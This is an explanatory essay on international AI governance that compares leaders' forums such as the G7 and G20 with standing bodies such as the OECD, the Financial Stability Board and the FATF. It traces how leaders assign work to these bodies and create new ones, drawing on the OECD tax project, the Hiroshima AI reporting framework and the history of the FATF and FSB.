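# Leaders' forums and standing bodies in international AI governance: who should do what

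## Leaders' forums and standing bodies: what they are and which ones deal with AI

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence in two kinds of international institution. A leaders' forum, such as the G7 or the G20, is a recurring meeting of heads of state or government, with no treaty and little or no staff. A standing body, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the Financial Stability Board, works continuously and has staff, members and a mandate that sets out its task, the powers to carry it out and often a deadline. Both now deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, governments disagree over which kind should lead and whether another institution is needed.

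Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, propose a new standing body, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. On 3 December Solomon called the matter urgent but would not confirm that the board will be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). By contrast, all G20 members in September endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines under which governments would avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, as Eastland reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, though that wording may cover only national regulators. The United Kingdom, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November,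 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. At the UN in September, 20 states signed a statement in favour of exploring an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. President Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN on the same day, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

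Much of the disagreement over who should do what in AI governance is about what each kind of institution can do. Leaders at a summit can agree on a compact in two days, for example, but they cannot test a model there.

### Two kinds of institution

Political scientists call a forum like the G20 an informal intergovernmental organisation. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, set out when states prefer this kind of organisation to a treaty-based one. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, refined the definition to three or more states whose senior representatives share explicit expectations without a treaty and meet repeatedly without a secretariat. A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and follows up on decisions. A formal organisation, such as NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, has both a treaty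 and a secretariat.

A state joins a formal organisation by ratifying its treaty, but a forum has no such procedure, so its existing members and the host decide who attends. The rank of those attending matters because a president or minister can commit a government politically, while a technical official usually cannot. A forum also has to borrow its staff. In the G20, the country in the chair acts as the secretariat for its year.

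The G7 and G20 normally make decisions by agreeing on a text that every member accepts. Formal organisations follow written rules, which may include votes and vetoes. Forums like the G7 and G20 have no legal power to compel anyone to act. A formal organisation has that power only where its treaty grants it, and in many cases it can only make recommendations.

"Standing body" is a wider term than "formal organisation" because many institutions have staff but no treaty. Examples include the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree common standards. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal 2011), a draft of the 2013 article, explains that the committee's conclusions have no legal force and that national authorities put them into effect under their own laws. Vabulas and Snidal treat formality as a spectrum for this reason,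 and their 2020 data set lists 235 borderline cases. The literature review *International AI Institutions* adds another intermediate type, the small unit that supports a single treaty, such as the one for the Biological Weapons Convention. A Canadian board that followed its model closely would also be an intermediate body, with permanent staff but no power to give orders.

### Speed against commitment

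Vabulas and Snidal give several reasons why states would choose the weaker form. An informal organisation is flexible, protects sovereignty, limits who has access to information, avoids bureaucracy and lets governments act quickly in the uncertainty of a crisis. One of their examples is a conference call among G20 governments in August 2011, while markets were falling. The governments did not announce the call and published no agenda or minutes. An organisation with disclosure rules would have found it hard to keep the call so private.

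Informality weakens continuity and commitment. A government can abandon an informal agreement about as easily as it made it. Because no parliament ratifies the agreement, nobody builds public support for it at home, and there is no debate that might hold ministers to their word. Above all, as Vabulas and Snidal stress in their 2011 draft, an informal organisation has no independent staff to monitor compliance. A formal organisation can provide such staff, but states give up some of their autonomy in return, and the bureaucracy occasionally develops aims its founders never intended.

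Their account assumes that, other things being equal, states prefer weaker institutions and take on stronger ones only when they must. If that is right, governments should use informal institutions where cheating is unlikely or does little harm, and formal ones where each government needs assurance that the others are complying.

Both halves of the argument apply to frontier AI. The 20 states asked at the UN for verification, a function that informal organisations lack. But advanced models also affect national security, where governments guard their autonomy most closely and have leaned towards informal organisations. In Vabulas and Snidal's 2020 data set of 149 informal organisations, 32% deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal ones. These figures show what states chose, not whether the choice worked, and the two scholars concede that they probably missed groups that left few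 traces.

Informal bodies can last for decades, and their number is growing faster than that of formal ones. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ran for 47 years without a secretariat of its own before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count a rise from 27 informal organisations in 1990 to more than 140, while formal ones increased only from 320 to 340.

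A forum may help a formal organisation or displace it, and a government's view of which it does can depend on whether it belongs to the forum. When G8 members agreed on a common position before meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), they thought they were making the Fund's work easier, but IMF members outside the G8 arrived to find the matter already decided.

### How a summit is prepared

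The G20 presidency rotates annually, and the country that holds it sets the priorities and draws up the guest list. The United States took over on 1 December 2025 with an agenda of deregulation, energy supply and new technology, and with four working groups to carry it out, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. It also announced that during its presidency it would not invite South Africa, a member, but would invite Poland, which is not a member. A host can do this because no treaty guarantees members a seat.

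Sherpas, the officials who prepare a summit for their leaders, do most of the negotiating. They meet throughout the year in a "sherpa track", while a parallel "finance track" covers economic questions. The United States scheduled the first meetings of both tracks for mid-December 2025, a year before the leaders were due to meet.

Ministers then take up particular subjects. The main meeting on AI was a two-day gathering of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who endorsed the Carolina Principles for adoption by leaders. The ministers' own declaration has six parts, which InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) lists as pro-innovation policy, technology for opportunity, skills, intellectual property, standards, and industrial investment. Officials have usually settled most of the wording of such texts before leaders see them.

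A summit normally produces a communiqué, a joint text that all members accept. If they cannot agree, the chair may issue a statement in its own name. The G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta ended with a chair's statement on 31 October 2026, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom. The Miami summit of 14–15 December could end with either type of document.

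The host also decides which standing bodies attend. The United States has not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to Miami, although the IMF has advised the G20 since its founding, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), which cites Reuters. Britain has indicated informally that it plans to invite them to Manchester, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which draws on the same Reuters report.

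A communiqué is not legally binding because nobody ratifies it and no court can apply it. *Soft Pooling* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2024) describes this arrangement, in which governments decide together without creating legal obligations or handing authority to anyone. Governments have some reason to comply, since one that breaks its word may find the next negotiation harder, but this reputational pressure is limited. G20 leaders could adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami and spend the following year negotiating a safety compact under a British chair, and the Principles would not legally prevent them.

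### The institutions in December 2026

No single institution is in charge of frontier AI. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, describes two newer efforts alongside the older clubs. One is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The other consists of a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue open to all UN member states, both of which grew out of the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

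The AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and each belongs to one state or, in Europe, to the EU. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is moving into the prime minister's office, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The institutes also form an international network, which the UK coordinates, according to DSIT, the British technology ministry. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) gave July 2026 as the date of the network's next meeting.

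Governments move freely between these settings. Within five days in September 2026, Canada raised AI safety with G20 ministers and its G7 counterparts and at the UN, as Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* and Karadeglija report. It raised the issue again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

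| Institution | Members | Legal form | Task on AI | Last or next meeting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, plus the EU | No treaty, no secretariat | Political direction; voluntary code for developers | Ministers discussed a safety body, 22 September 2026 | Narcity |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | No treaty, no secretariat | Political direction; Carolina Principles | Miami, 14–15 December 2026; Manchester, 27–28 November 2027 | myportal.gr |
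| AI summits | Governments and others, at the host's invitation | No treaty, no secretariat | Declarations and pledges | New Delhi, February 2026; Switzerland, 2027 | Oweke |
| US–China leaders' talks | Two states | No treaty, no secretariat | AI as one item among several | Washington, September 2026 | Eastland |
| APEC | Pacific-rim economies | No founding treaty; small secretariat | Discussion | Shenzhen, November 2026 | EconoTimes |
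| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | UN process | Exchange of practice; summaries for later talks | Geneva session set for July 2026; New York to follow | Oweke |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Experts | UN body | Scientific assessment | Review of its future due October 2027–August 2028 | Oweke |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | UN Charter | Peace and security; hearings on AI | AI session, 23 September 2026 | Karadeglija |
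| OECD | Mostly advanced economies | Treaty and secretariat | Policy norms and analysis | Works all year | *International AI Institutions* |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU at the outset | No treaty; UK coordinates | Methods for testing models | Meeting planned for July 2026 | Reuters |
| Financial Stability Board | Financial authorities | No treaty; secretariat | Financial stability; model for Canada's proposal | Works all year | Global News |

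Of these, only the Security Council can impose a duty on a state that has not agreed to it, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. None of them has direct authority over an AI company. National governments have that authority, as does the EU in Europe.

### Four tasks

Any arrangement for governing frontier AI has to assign four tasks: setting direction, doing the technical work, providing money and authority, and checking that promises are kept. *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals into seven models, from scientific consensus-building to the distribution of benefits. Most of these models involve more than one of the four tasks. A body that enforces restrictions, for instance, needs legal authority as well as inspectors, and an emergency body needs all four tasks done at short notice.

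Setting direction means deciding which risks matter, what result governments want, who should produce it and by when. Leaders are well placed to do this because they can overrule their own ministries and trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. But their priorities can also change. The G7 had pioneered a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, but *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that its leaders' statement of June 2025 focused mainly on growth and adoption.

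The technical work of testing models, writing standards and assessing the science requires specialists who stay in their jobs after the leaders' meetings end. In April 2026 Britain's institute evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Canada's board would also evaluate models, before their release. Specialists also need data. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who point out that climate scientists work from rich, open data, while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need.

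Access therefore depends on money and authority, which national governments mostly hold. Canada has put $150 million into the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, and this week gave its own safety institute $2 million for research on cyber defence. Authority is scarcer than money. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants developers to disclose risks and report incidents, which a legislature can require but a summit text cannot. In the United States, where several leading developers are based, testing before release was still voluntary in September, according to InfoCom.

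Someone other than the party that made a promise needs to check that it is kept. States can examine one another (peer review) or let in outside experts, as Burnham proposes for companies. Under the G7 code, by contrast, developers report on themselves.

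## How leaders give work to standing bodies

When the members of a leaders' forum want a plan, a standard or an assessment, they usually ask a standing body to produce it. The OECD has done this for the G20 on corporate tax since 2012 and for the G7 on AI since 2024. The two projects began similarly, but the tax project changed national laws, while the AI project has so far produced voluntary company reports.

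### From request to report

A full cycle has seven steps, and it can break down at any of them.

1. Leaders name a problem. Because every member has to accept the wording, it can end up too vague to act on. In Pittsburgh in 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term, but they did not define which subsidies were inefficient.
2. Leaders ask a body for a plan. A usable request names the body, the product and the date. Leaders may instead choose a body that lacks the necessary expertise, or one whose members do not include the countries that matter.
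3. The body drafts. Its staff write the text, but its member governments negotiate it, and national experts can defend their own systems for years. The staff may also depend on data that companies will not share.
4. Ministers review the draft. They can settle disputes that officials could not, but they can also remove the demanding parts so that the text is ready in time for the summit.
5. Leaders endorse the result. In a communiqué, to "endorse" a plan is stronger than to "welcome" it, and much stronger than to "take note" of it. Even a full endorsement commits only the government of the day.
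6. States implement the plan. This often requires legislation, which a leader may not be able to deliver. G20 governments agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more votes in the IMF, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.
7. The body reports back on what states have done. By then the forum may have a new chair with other priorities, and the body may have nothing to go on except what the states report about themselves.

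### Steering without authority

The G20 cannot order the OECD to do anything, but it can enlist the OECD's help. In *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl call this approach orchestration. An institution enlists a willing intermediary to influence a target that the institution cannot command itself. In return, it offers the intermediary support, such as public endorsement, money or a place at its meetings. In the tax project, the G20 was the orchestrator, the OECD was the intermediary, and the targets were national governments and, through them, multinational companies.

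Orchestration differs from delegation, in which governments hand over authority under agreed terms and can take it back if they dislike the work. An orchestrator hands over no authority, so it can withdraw only its support.

A leaders' forum can successfully give work to a standing body only if a capable one already exists, since nobody can recruit and train a specialist staff between two summits. The body also has to want roughly what the leaders want, because they cannot force it to act. Their endorsement must also give the body something it lacks, such as access to countries outside its membership or a deadline that its own members would never have accepted.

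The theory fits the G20 imperfectly because the forum and the bodies it steers share members. In 2012, 11 of the G20's 19 member countries also belonged to the OECD, and the same finance ministries sent officials to both. Some of what looks like one institution steering another is governments instructing themselves through a second channel. This speeds up the work while they agree, but a powerful government that changes its mind can obstruct it in both places.

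### The G20, the OECD and corporate tax

Countries tax each subsidiary of a multinational company separately. The company can therefore place a patent or brand with a subsidiary in a low-tax country and charge its other subsidiaries for using it, which moves profit out of the countries where it does most of its business. In 2015 the OECD estimated that this avoidance cost governments $100–240 billion a year, or 4–10% of global corporate income tax revenue.

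The OECD had tried to deal with part of this problem before. It published a report on harmful tax competition in 1998, but the project lost much of its force in 2001, when the new US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for central parts of it. The organisation already had the expertise but lacked steady political backing from its largest member.

G20 leaders addressed the subject in one sentence of their Los Cabos declaration in June 2012. They repeated that governments needed to prevent "base erosion and profit shifting", the official name for this kind of tax avoidance, and promised to follow the OECD's ongoing work. In November their finance ministers asked for a progress report, which the OECD published in February 2013. In July it published a plan of 15 actions with a timetable running to the end of 2015. The finance ministers approved the plan that month in Moscow,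 and leaders endorsed it in St Petersburg in September.

The G20's involvement also brought in eight G20 countries that did not belong to the OECD, including China, India and Brazil, which joined the negotiations on an equal footing with OECD members. The OECD delivered the full package in October 2015, and leaders endorsed it in Antalya the following month.

Much of the package consisted of recommendations, but four measures were minimum standards. Every participating government promised to adopt these four, and the governments agreed to review one another's compliance. One of the standards requires large multinational groups to report to tax authorities their revenue, profit, tax and number of staff in each country. The negotiators did not agree on how to tax digital companies that sell in a country where they have hardly any presence, although this was one of the problems that had most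 angered the public.

Rules against profit shifting do little good if low-tax countries don't adopt them. In 2016 the OECD and the G20 therefore opened the project to any country that committed to the four standards. This larger group, the Inclusive Framework, had 140 members by 2021. It took up the unresolved question of how to tax digital companies and developed two proposals. One would let countries tax a share of the profits that about a hundred very large companies make from customers there. The other would set a minimum tax rate.

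The talks stalled in 2020 but moved quickly once the Biden administration backed a minimum tax rate in spring 2021. G7 finance ministers agreed in June on a rate of at least 15%. In October, 136 of the Inclusive Framework's 140 members accepted a 15% rate and the plan to share out profits. G20 leaders endorsed the deal in Rome at the end of that month.

The minimum tax applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a French group pays 5% on its profits in a low-tax country. That country can collect the ten percentage points needed to reach the 15% minimum. If it does not, France can collect them from the parent company. If France had no such rule, other countries where the group operates could collect them instead. A low-tax country therefore has little reason to refuse to adopt the tax, since other countries could collect the revenue it gave up.

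EU members, Britain, Japan and others wrote the minimum tax into law, mostly starting in 2024, but the US Congress never did. On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. He also told the Treasury to prepare responses to foreign taxes on American companies. Republicans in Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop rule.

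In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to an exemption for American-owned groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The Inclusive Framework adopted the exemption in January 2026. Other countries may no longer use the parent-company rule or the backstop to top up the tax of a group with an American parent. The justification is that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A country may still charge a top-up on the profits such a group makes there. Governments plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

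The leaders gave the work priority and deadlines and brought in large economies outside the OECD, but they supplied very little of the content. The work also progressed because governments needed revenue after the financial crisis, and because British parliamentary hearings on Starbucks, Amazon and Google in late 2012 had made fighting tax avoidance a popular cause.

The American withdrawal showed that one government could undo only part of this. Trump ended US cooperation with a memorandum, which further weakened the proposal to share out the profits of the largest companies. That proposal depended on a treaty that negotiators had published in 2023 and that no government has signed. But Trump could not repeal taxes that other countries' parliaments had passed, so his administration had to bargain over them. It won a large exemption, and the rest of the system stayed in place.

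### The Hiroshima code and the company reports

The G7's work on AI followed the same early steps. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. Digital ministers adopted a policy framework that December, and leaders later endorsed it, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The process's main instrument for companies is a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

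In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the ministers committed to monitoring how companies applied the code. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to design a way to do this, and leaders backed the idea at their summit in Apulia, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections covering topics from risk assessment to safety research.

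According to the OECD's list, organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. About a third of the organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again. The total is also a poor measure of frontier AI coverage, because the OECD accepts reports from almost any kind of organisation. For example, a Korean preparatory school has filed twice, and the company that runs the Paris metro has filed once.

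Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey of the AI community, and interviewed people who had designed or used the system. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. This variation makes it hard to compare, for example, how two developers test for the same danger.

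The larger problem was a lack of evidence. Companies described safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they rarely gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because many items on the questionnaire covered whether an organisation did something, but not how. Some leading developers, which had the most to report, relied heavily on their own published policies and did not clearly explain how these worked in practice.

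The reports still have some uses. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had helped their technical, legal and executive teams work together. The same companies strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalise honesty. Without some comparison, though, a careful developer gains little from being more open than its rivals.

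Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, no one is responsible for checking whether the reports are true. The secretariat confirms only that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It may request further information that is not for publication, and it may remove an organisation from the list of participants if its report turns out to be inaccurate. In practice, though, a correction would depend on a journalist, researcher or employee pointing out the error.

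The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May, with simpler forms and separate questions for those who build models and those who use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and about 20 had done so by the end of November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not. At the launch, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, cited the 25 reports from the first year, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called a modest result. The OECD has since begun publishing analyses of the new reports, including one on how organisations govern AI agents.

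The Hiroshima Process reached the endorsement stage of the cycle but largely skipped implementation by states. The tax standards obliged governments to change their laws, and those laws bound companies. The Hiroshima code is addressed directly to companies, which face no penalty for ignoring it. Of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire, fewer than half filed a report in the first round. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed. They also suggest that governments could create an incentive by taking good reports into account when they buy AI systems or fund projects. G7 governments could do this without a new treaty or institution, but by 2025 their leaders' attention had moved towards growth and adoption.

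### The request at Evian

A year later, leaders had returned to the risks of AI because models could find flaws in the software banks rely on. Reuters reported from the Evian summit in June 2026 that G7 leaders would assign finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets (*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, The Straits Times).

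The text the leaders adopted on 17 June is weaker. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, in coordination with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. The leaders set no deadlines for these requests and did not ask for a report back.

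Elsewhere in the same statement, leaders called on the IMF and the OECD to "monitor and report on" how the policies of major economies contribute to global imbalances in trade and investment. This request was firmer than the one they made on AI, where they turned mainly to their own ministers. They may have chosen softer wording on AI because they disagreed about what an assessment should lead to, but they gave no reason in the statement.

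The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto takes a more favourable view of the summit. It found that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the total than before but had more substance, and it pointed to the leaders' session with AI executives. The session may have improved the leaders' understanding of the technology, but it did not give any official a document to write.

The only public follow-up appears to be a meeting of G7 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August. Advanced AI models were one of its main subjects, alongside the world economy and Ukraine, according to Adnkronos' *G20 finance leaders kick off meeting in U.S* (2026). The meeting fulfilled the leaders' request for further discussion. The cyber expert group may have done more privately, since discussions of weaknesses in bank software are rarely suitable for publication.

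### When a standing body warns the ministers

A standing body can also bring a problem to the governments it serves. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, did this as chair of the Financial Stability Board in a two-page letter, dated 28 August 2026, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The board published the letter on 31 August, the day the ministers and governors began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

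Bailey's most immediate concern was cyber risk. He wrote that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of attacks and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on the same few technology providers (quoted in Muncaster, 2026). He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch after an attack. He also made a request that went well beyond finance, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised as a call for governments to take steps, as a priority, to support the safe and responsible release of models. According to Seers of Reuters, he warned that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

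The ministers did not take up that request at Asheville, and they gave the board no new task on frontier models. In the chair's statement of 1 September, the G20 (2026) welcomed investment in AI and recognised "the importance of addressing risks", including those to the financial sector. Ministers also looked forward to the board's finished paper on sound practices for adopting AI. But the board had opened its consultation on that paper on 10 June, more than two months before the letter, and the paper is about adopting AI responsibly, not about when developers release it. In the same statement, ministers told the OECD that they expected, by the end of the year, an interim report on how tax systems affect business dynamism.

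China's objections do not seem to explain the omission. The meeting ended with a chair's statement because China rejected four paragraphs. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton 2026) lists China's complaints, which concerned matters such as trade imbalances, critical minerals, debt and shipping, but not AI. Kirton counts 41 commitments in the statement, including one on AI and another related to it. He concludes that the finance ministers largely left AI to the innovation ministers, who endorsed the Carolina Principles.

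A more charitable explanation is timing, since Bailey's letter was only four days old when the ministers' meeting ended. But his warning was not entirely new, because the Financial Stability Board had already given the G20 a report on AI-related vulnerabilities in finance.

The board said it was considering what it could do within its mandate. It can advise authorities on how banks should prepare for attacks and recover from them. But it has no say over when a developer may release a model, so Bailey had to put that request to governments.

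## How leaders create new standing bodies

When a body's mandate doesn't cover a problem, as the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) doesn't cover the release of AI models, leaders can widen the mandate or create another body. Writing in IPS Journal a month after the UN Security Council's session on AI, a former OECD chief of staff and G20 sherpa argues that governments can do this quickly when they want to. Oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil shock, and the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. On this account, governments started with the job the new body had to do and did not wait for a perfect institutional fit.

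Leaders can announce a body in a sentence or two of a communiqué, but to be useful it needs members, a host, staff, money, a standard to apply and a way to check compliance. Leaders usually choose the members and write the mandate, and an older organisation supplies much of the rest. The OECD in Paris became the host of both the energy agency and the FATF. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own, hosts the FSB and pays for nearly all of it. The bodies created at the AI summits have no such host and depend on national governments.

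Leaders have created new bodies instead of using existing ones for two main reasons. First, each existing body may cover only part of the problem. In December 1988, for example, governments adopted a UN convention that required its parties to make laundering drug money a crime, and the Basel Committee published principles for keeping criminals out of banks. But no institution dealt with both criminal law and bank supervision. Second, an existing body may have the expertise but the wrong members, as the FSB's predecessor did in 2008.

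### The Financial Action Task Force

The UN estimated that drug trafficking earned about $300 billion worldwide in 1987. Traffickers moved the money through ordinary banks, and investigators often lost track of it once it crossed a border. Many governments had no laws against money laundering. At their Paris summit in July 1989, G7 leaders set up a task force to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were already doing about it and propose further measures, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history for the organisation's 30th anniversary. The leaders wanted a report by April 1990.

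Besides the G7 countries and the European Commission, the task force included eight other countries with relevant experience or a particular stake in the problem. Among them were Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria, whose banks were known for secrecy. Rules written by the G7 alone would not have covered some of the places where the money was going.

In 1990 the task force issued 40 Recommendations on criminal law, bank regulation and international cooperation. They now require governments to make money laundering a crime, to make banks find out who really owns the money they handle, and to set up a financial intelligence unit, an agency that receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The Recommendations are not a treaty, so each country has to write them into its own law. By 1994, 19 members already obliged banks to report suspicious transactions, two years before the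 FATF made this a requirement.

The FATF began checking compliance in 1991 by asking members to report on themselves. It soon added a form of peer review called mutual evaluation, in which a team of experts from other member countries examined how far a government had carried out the Recommendations. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to go first, in September 1991. Today the team also visits the country, and other governments may comment on its draft report. The plenary, where all members meet, then debates and approves the report before publication, and the FATF follows up on the weaknesses.

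By 1993 nearly all members had made laundering drug money a crime. The anniversary history credits the Recommendations and the pressure of peer review. These probably explain part of the change, but the 1988 UN convention also required it, so some governments would have made it anyway.

In the early 2000s, assessors found that many countries had copied the Recommendations into law but did little with them. Some authorities could not use financial intelligence in an investigation, and some supervisors never checked whether banks were identifying their customers. Since 2013, assessors have therefore given separate ratings for the rules and for 11 practical results, such as whether police use financial intelligence and whether countries help one another with cases.

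Those ratings are the best evidence on what the FATF has achieved, and they are mixed. By April 2019, 42 of the 75 countries assessed under the new method were rated substantially or highly effective in international cooperation. On preventing criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, 44% were rated low, 46% moderate and none high. The anniversary history also reports individual successes, such as Spain winning eight times as many convictions for money laundering in 2015 as in 2002. But convictions measure the work of police and courts, not whether criminals launder less money than before.

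A critical evaluation can embarrass a government without changing what it does. In 2000 the FATF therefore began to publish the names of countries and territories with weak controls. It named 23 under the original procedure, and all of them eventually came off the list. Under the current procedure, the FATF can review a country that has poor ratings, for example on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or that will not allow timely publication of its evaluation. It then agrees a plan and timetable with the government. It publishes one list of countries working through such a plan and another of higher-risk countries. For those on the second list, it asks all governments to make their banks take extra care or, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures.

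By February 2019 the FATF had reviewed 81 countries, named 69 of them and removed 44 after reforms. Naming affects members and non-members alike, because foreign banks then charge more to do business in the country or stop doing business there. Russia and Israel were on the FATF's list in 2000 and later joined the organization, Russia in 2003 and Israel in 2018.

The group the leaders created remained formally temporary for 30 years. Its members repeatedly renewed its mandate and gave it more to do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it took on terrorist financing and had new standards ready by the end of October. In 2012 it added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. In April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended and agreed to meet more often and to change how the organisation was funded (FATF 2019). The time limits probably made the task force easier to found, since a sceptical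 government could expect it to end within a few years. They also gave members regular chances to decide whether to keep it.

The FATF began with three full-time staff and had about 50 by 2019. A few years later it had 71, including officials on loan from governments, and a yearly budget of €12.9 million, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*. Ministers have since promised more core funding, as WTTL reported when Indonesia became the 40th member. The members suspended Russia, one of the 40, in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension was still in force when the FATF (2025) reported on its October plenary.

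In March 2019 the UN Security Council gave an FATF standard legal force, which the G7 could not have done. Its Resolution 2462, which borrowed the FATF's text, requires all states to make the financing of terrorists a crime, even where nobody can link the money to a particular attack. The FATF could only recommend this because it lacks the Council's legal authority.

### The Financial Stability Board

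The FSB also began with the G7. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum, which brought together their financial authorities, the IMF and other international bodies. Its mandate dates from 20 February 1999, and it first met that April in Washington. One of its first jobs was to collect existing international standards for banks, insurers and markets and pick 12 that every country should adopt as a priority.

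The forum had little success in getting other countries to adopt the 12 standards. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) traces the difficulty to membership. The countries whose practices the standards were supposed to improve had no seat in the forum, and developing countries had few seats in the committees that wrote the standards. They had little reason to feel bound by the standards.

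The 2008 crisis gave the G7 a reason to share control of the Financial Stability Forum. At the Washington summit in November, G20 leaders called for the forum to expand its membership. On 2 April 2009, in London, they re-established it as the Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate and all the G20 countries as members. They could do this in less than five months because they were rebuilding a body that already had an office in Basel, a small staff and a set of standards. They added members, political backing and a promise by those members to submit to review.

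The FSB acquired its legal form later, in stages. Leaders endorsed a charter at Pittsburgh in September 2009 and a stronger version at Los Cabos in June 2012. In January 2013 the FSB became an association under Swiss law, a form that sports clubs can also use. Mark Carney, then the FSB's chair, signed the *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (2013). He is now Canada's prime minister and wants a similar board for technology.

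The FSB's 70 members are ten international bodies, including the IMF, the OECD and the Basel Committee, and institutions from 25 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. A large economy usually has three seats. The United States sends the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, while Indonesia sends its finance ministry and central bank. Another 70 jurisdictions can follow the work and comment on it through six regional groups. Russia is formally a member, but its authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now.

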